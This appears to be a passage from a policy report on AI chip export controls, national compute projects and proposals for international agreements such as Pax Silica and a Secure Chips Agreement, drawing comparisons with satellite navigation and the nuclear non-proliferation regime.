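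The best open models are still weaker than the best closed ones, at least at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe another part of the British and American government test of Kimi K3, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

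This hedge also depends on governments. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their next models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a joint defense of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained and the machines to run them.

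Time helps the countries that are behind, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability halves roughly every eight months. After two years a developer needs only an eighth as much, even on the same chips. Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) models how this affects governments trying to keep dangerous AI from untrustworthy actors, and finds that export controls can weaken even if nobody changes them. Controls work for a limited period, which governments should use to prepare other defenses. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and calls the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, partly because developers can now improve models without more hardware. Chips do stop being a chokepoint for any fixed level of ability, but the leading developers benefit from the same improvements and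 have many more chips, so the gap at the top need not close.

### Home computing power on American chips

Many governments want data centers of their own. In 2025 the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

The EU is planning "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest. A year later it had delayed its formal call for proposals, and nobody had started building. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, also received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, and was running about 100,000 of them by December. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was planning seven gigafactories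 for about €30 billion. Together they would hold about 700,000 chips, while Colossus 2, a single site owned by Elon Musk's company, already has about 550,000.

The gigafactories would still run on imported chips. According to a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concluded that when a government builds a national data center to escape American cloud companies, it mostly moves its dependence to another layer of American technology.

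Owning chips still helps a government, because they keep working after a ban on new sales. But companies replace AI servers every three to six years, so ownership delays the problem by about that long.

### The satellite navigation precedent

Other countries have built their own versions of an American technology before. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI, because even allies did not fully trust Washington's assurances.

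The comparison applies to both the motive and the time required. European governments approved Galileo in 2002, and it began offering services in 2016. A country that decides today to stop depending on American chips would probably wait at least as long.

Making chips is harder than building a navigation system because every data center needs its own chips, while about thirty satellites can serve any number of users. A chip that matches Nvidia's today will also be well behind in three years, whereas a navigation signal stays useful for decades. Europe could build satellites largely with its own industry, but the best chip factories are in Taiwan and depend on American technology. A European company could design its own AI chip and have TSMC make it, but the chip would probably still fall under American law because of the foreign direct product rule.

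Chips are in one respect easier to replace than satellite navigation, because a chip that is half as fast can do the same calculations in twice the time, while a navigation system missing half its satellites has gaps in coverage. A country does not need chips as fast as Nvidia's to keep its hospitals and tax office running.

### Have Washington's reversals made buyers hedge?

Some governments have talked about hedging. After the June cutoff, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Chatham House had argued in April that American unpredictability gave middle powers reason to be careful, and that the growth of national AI programs reflected this. Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American.

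Malaysia has come closest to choosing Huawei. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, relays a Bloomberg report from September that the government was leaning toward the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, and the 910C is one of the three models that BIS named in its May 2025 guidance. The government had signed nothing, and the number of chips was unclear.

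In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national system running on Huawei chips, but her office retracted the remarks without explanation after BIS issued its guidance (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025). Other buyers moved toward American suppliers. The EU, for example, made its $40 billion chip commitment three months after Washington abandoned the diffusion rule. As of June 2026, Huawei was still only considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

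These efforts also have motives besides concern about American export policy. Malaysia wants its project to give it more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), and it might want that even if US policy were perfectly predictable. India supports models trained on Indian languages, which foreign companies have less reason to serve well. The EU began a program of smaller "AI factories" in 2024, before the diffusion rule existed.

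Washington's reversals have probably given governments another reason to hedge, but very few have yet bought alternatives to American chips. Lack of supply explains this at least as well as loyalty does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's remaining 910Cs depend on Korean memory that Epoch expects to run out in 2026, so Malaysia may struggle to place a second order for the chip even if it defies Washington.

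### What a state can own

Woodward and Rogoyski separate the parts of AI that a smaller state can control from the part it cannot. Their cost estimates are rough:

| Capability | Approximate cost | Realistic for most states? |
|---|---|---|
| Running open or licensed models on domestic servers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal work | Yes |
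| Adapting open models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Yes |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes |
| Training models at the frontier | Billions of dollars, rising every year | No |

The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If a run costs $1 billion in 2027 and that trend continues, a state that wants to keep up will pay

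$1 billion × 2.4<sup>3</sup> ≈ $14 billion

for one in 2030. Growth may slow as power and capital run short, but a state would also need researchers, whom the leading companies pay very highly. No country apart from the United States and China is on a credible path to doing this alone.

Most public services don't need the most advanced models. A health ministry in Jakarta could run an open model on a few dozen chips of almost any make and keep its patients' records in the country. American conditions would matter little to it, because it could buy older chips second-hand or use Huawei's, at some legal risk. Defending a power grid against hackers is more demanding, because the attackers may have better models than the defenders. For that, Indonesia would still want either the best closed models, which the US government has shown it can withdraw, or large numbers of chips, which Indonesian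 companies have needed an American license to import since November 2026.

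## Does unilateral control help or hinder international agreement?

Most countries cannot yet replace American chips, so Washington could offer them access in return for an international agreement. Supporters of acting alone at first say that other governments join once a working control exists. Critics argue that imposed terms make partners less willing to commit and encourage rivals to impose terms of their own. Since 2022 the controls have led two governments whose companies make chipmaking machines to join, but they have produced no comparable agreement with the countries that only buy chips.

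### The Netherlands and Japan

Chip factories need machines from a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. When BIS restricted sales of American machines to China in October 2022, it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls, or Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken the business that American companies lost. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and Dutch controls on some of ASML's advanced machines took effect in September.

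Neither government copied the American rule. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had said that the Netherlands would not adopt the American measures one for one. Neither rule named China, and each government decides for itself which sales to license.

The chip controls are the clearest case of control coming first and agreement later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield describes them as a regime that began as largely unilateral and that American allies then joined. But Belfield attributes the allies' choice to shared concern about China's capabilities and to alliance politics, both of which would have existed without the American rule. Diplomacy had also worked before the rule existed. In 2019, three years earlier, the Dutch government withheld a license for ASML's most advanced machine after American officials lobbied against its sale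 to China.

American pressure became easier to see in October 2023, when BIS applied its zero threshold for American content to some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. After the Netherlands put those machines under its own controls in September 2024, ASML applied for licenses to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government regained the power to decide on Dutch exports, on condition that it used that power much as Washington wanted. Gruber's theory of go-it-alone power describes this kind of consent well, since Washington had already removed the option of selling freely.

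### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. By June 2026 it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The EU joined that month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

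The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. Members also recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, a phrase that leaves each government with its own rules. They do not adopt the American chip controls or gain a say in them.

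On November 15, 2026, the United States signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration, with nine other members: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they want to protect, among other things, technologies that could give hostile actors a military advantage and infrastructure such as ports and energy networks. They also proposed five working groups. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the signatories did not specify how they would carry out these commitments. The State Department had said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish that any of it had been spent.

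The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify cargo cryptographically and speed up trusted shipments. Bean points out that this kind of tracking could eventually help BIS enforce export controls on AI chips, and that a later phase of the project would include Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica.

Singapore's experience shows that joining an international agreement does little to help a country buy chips. Its government signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15. The next day BIS released the rule that requires a license to send advanced AI chips there. The UAE also signed, but it had secured easier access for its chosen companies through a separate deal four months earlier.

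The coalition is also hard to attribute to the chip controls. The United States launched it two months after China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and much of the founding text concerns minerals, dumping and excessive dependence on particular suppliers. Access to American chips may still have attracted some members, especially in the Gulf.

At the June summit, 35 economies also signed a joint statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The coalition's broadest agreement on AI thus moves away from common safety rules.

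### How nuclear suppliers did it

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped build the atomic bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses under international supervision, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote those uses and inspect them.

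The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned this into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Under Article III, members may export nuclear material and equipment to those states only under IAEA safeguards. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate toward disarmament. Many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that commitment, but almost every state has joined.

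After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven nuclear supplier states began meeting in London to agree on common export conditions. The group included the Soviet Union, because it also did not want other countries to get nuclear weapons. China is now the main target of the chip controls, so its government has no similar reason to help enforce them.

Other suppliers eventually adopted one unilateral American rule on nuclear exports. In 1978 Congress required countries that bought American reactors or fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection, not just the ones that used American supplies. Most other suppliers did not adopt the same condition until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons program.

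But the 1978 law also led Washington to break a promise. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to an American-built power plant at Tarapur, in India. India, which had prompted the law, would not accept the new inspections, so Washington stopped supplying the fuel, and France took over in 1982. The United States lost its influence over the plant, and India still did not open all its facilities to inspectors. The American rule did become the international standard, but only after 14 years and a crisis.

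### Two proposals for an agreement on chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follows the nuclear design. An International AI Agency would develop safety and security standards for the most powerful AI systems and monitor whether states followed them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to states that did not comply. Belfield argues that the threat would last because newer chips would soon overtake any that companies stockpiled. The agreement would also need only a few active participants, since the companies at the main chokepoints are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

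Belfield would start with a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second step would be a record of who is responsible for each chip, backed by random audits. Members would then require security features in the chips themselves, and only after that withhold chips from states outside the agency.

Random audits make verification much cheaper than a full count. Suppose a company has diverted 1 percent of its chips, and an inspector picks 300 entries from the registry at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is

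1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 percent

Larger gaps show up faster. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, so ten random picks would have found a missing one with a probability of

1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 99 percent

An inspector would know the same day that the company had a missing chip to explain. The explanation may be innocent, and the inspector would still need the host government's permission to enter.

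The agency would write the rules, but Belfield thinks its members would more likely be American allies, without China. An excluded state would therefore have to meet standards it had no part in writing, and could buy chips again once the members found it compliant. Belfield concedes that critics could call this unfair, as they do the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent it.

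The offer to China has lost much of its appeal since Belfield made it in 2024. Belfield assumed that bipartisan support would keep the controls in place, so that a verified commitment would be China's main way back to advanced chips. But the Trump administration then approved more than 879,000 chips for China without asking for any safeguards on AI development, and Beijing turned most of them away. Since Beijing refused chips on those easy terms, it is unlikely to accept inspections to get them. Belfield's bargain probably suits third countries better now, since most of them want American chips and can't get good substitutes in large numbers.

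Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a much looser compute coalition, a network of democracies with no formal international structure. Members would build data centers in each other's countries and cooperate on minerals, safety research and incident reporting. They also suggest that members get better access to chips under tiers "negotiated with allies rather than imposed unilaterally". This would keep the diffusion rule's basic idea but give allies a say in the terms.

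Their best argument for why Washington would negotiate is electricity. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, so an ally that can connect data centers quickly has something valuable to trade. That gives Canada and Finland more bargaining power than they had under the diffusion rule, when buyers had little to offer except compliance.

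The United States and its democratic partners would write the coalition's rules, issue by issue. The proposal makes no clear offer to excluded states. According to the proposal, a comfortable democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, which would benefit everyone to some extent. But a government outside the coalition would gain nothing by adopting the members' standards, and would have a reason to consider the international AI bodies that China has proposed.

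| | Who writes the rules | What excluded states could gain | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regime | Treaty members, the IAEA and a group of suppliers | Peaceful nuclear technology, if they join and accept inspections | The treaty is, though members can withdraw |
| Pax Silica | The members, with Washington as convener | No stated benefit | No |
| Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) | An international agency, probably of US allies | Advanced chips, once members find them compliant | Yes |
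| Compute coalition (proposed) | The United States and other democracies | No stated benefit | Only where members agree on specific rules |

### Resentment and broken promises

The EU, India and Israel all objected to their treatment under the diffusion rule but have since joined Pax Silica, though by then Washington had dropped the rule and was asking for much less. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser who supports the coalition, warns in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) that treating partners "as vassals rather than stakeholders" would produce a backlash. There has already been one in the Philippines, where tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub (Maxwell, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, 2026). However, they were protesting against a very large development in their own country,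 which is little evidence of attitudes to chip licenses.

Washington has also given buyer countries little reason to cooperate. Malaysia introduced its own export permit for AI chips, and Singapore prosecuted suspected smugglers, but BIS put both on its November 2026 list. BIS can cite the smuggling that continued despite these measures. Even so, Malaysia lost its license-free access to chips after introducing a control, whereas the Dutch government regained authority over its exports by doing so.

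US policy reversals may do more damage than resentment, because buyers would have to make burdensome commitments before they received most of the benefits. A government that spent the spring of 2025 passing laws to get its chip ceiling doubled would have gained nothing from them by May. After that, a parliament considering Belfield's agreement would want to know what would stop the next American president from abandoning it.

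Governments that buy chips want international talks to help them build AI capacity. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that consultations for a 2026 international dialogue on AI drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty served both interests by offering technology in return for inspections. The United States could make a similar offer with chips, but it took part in the dialogue only at working level.

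### China's version

On October 9, 2025, less than two weeks after BIS issued its affiliates rule, China announced export controls of much the same design. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of the American de minimis rule, foreign direct product rule and 50 percent rule for affiliates. China had never before applied its export controls to foreign-made goods in this way.

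The new rules required foreign companies to get Beijing's approval before exporting certain goods that contained Chinese rare earths. The rules covered goods related to chips and AI, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Certain magnets and other products needed approval if the rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. A German magnet worth $100 would have needed a Chinese license if it contained 10 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths, whereas the usual American limit would be $25.

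In November 2025, China suspended its October rare earth controls for a year, and it later extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS's rule on affiliates is suspended until the same day. If both suspensions lapse, a Malaysian server maker could need US permission for its chips and Chinese permission for some of its magnets.

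China's second measure copies the US controls less closely. On October 16, 2026, the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited or restricted exports. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and design technology for some advanced AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need licenses to deploy models overseas if the models contain restricted technology, but not to let foreigners use them through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The government says the revision is routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

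China had apparently not adopted a final version by early December, although a separate registration requirement took effect on the day it published the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Like ordinary export controls, the draft would restrict technology leaving China, and it would not cover foreign-made goods. It matters to third countries mainly because some hope to rely on Chinese models instead of American ones.

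The resemblance between Chinese and American controls, and their timing, suggest that China learned this method from Washington, at least for rare earths. American measures against Huawei were probably a more important lesson than the AI chip controls, since China's 2020 export control law already allowed for claims over conduct abroad two years before the first of those controls. Beijing also had its own reasons to use its rare earths, which American restraint on chips would not have removed.

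China's own unilateral control did produce an agreement of a sort, since each government suspended its rule in return for the other's restraint. China could negotiate this because it could hurt the United States, which Malaysia and Poland cannot do. The truce protects third countries only by accident, and it was last extended for two months.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence that unilateral control helps comes mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, allies that already worried about China. Washington also needed their cooperation, so it had to give them something. Their example supports the fairly narrow claim that a unilateral rule can speed up an agreement among the few countries that make a technology. Pax Silica adds little evidence, since its members have not bound themselves to anything and BIS can still restrict their chips.

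China's rare earth rules are the most solid evidence that unilateral control hinders agreement, even if Washington was only one of their causes. The damage from resentment and reversals is plausible but harder to measure, because a government that decides not to seek an agreement usually leaves no public record of that decision.

Neither side can show how buyers would respond to a real bargain, because Washington has never kept an offer open long enough for anyone to find out. It may not be able to offer one indefinitely. The nuclear suppliers took 14 years to adopt the condition the United States set in 1978, and the best reactor designs changed slowly in that time. Chips and models change much faster, and access to American chips will be worth less in a negotiation once buyers can get enough computing power from Huawei.
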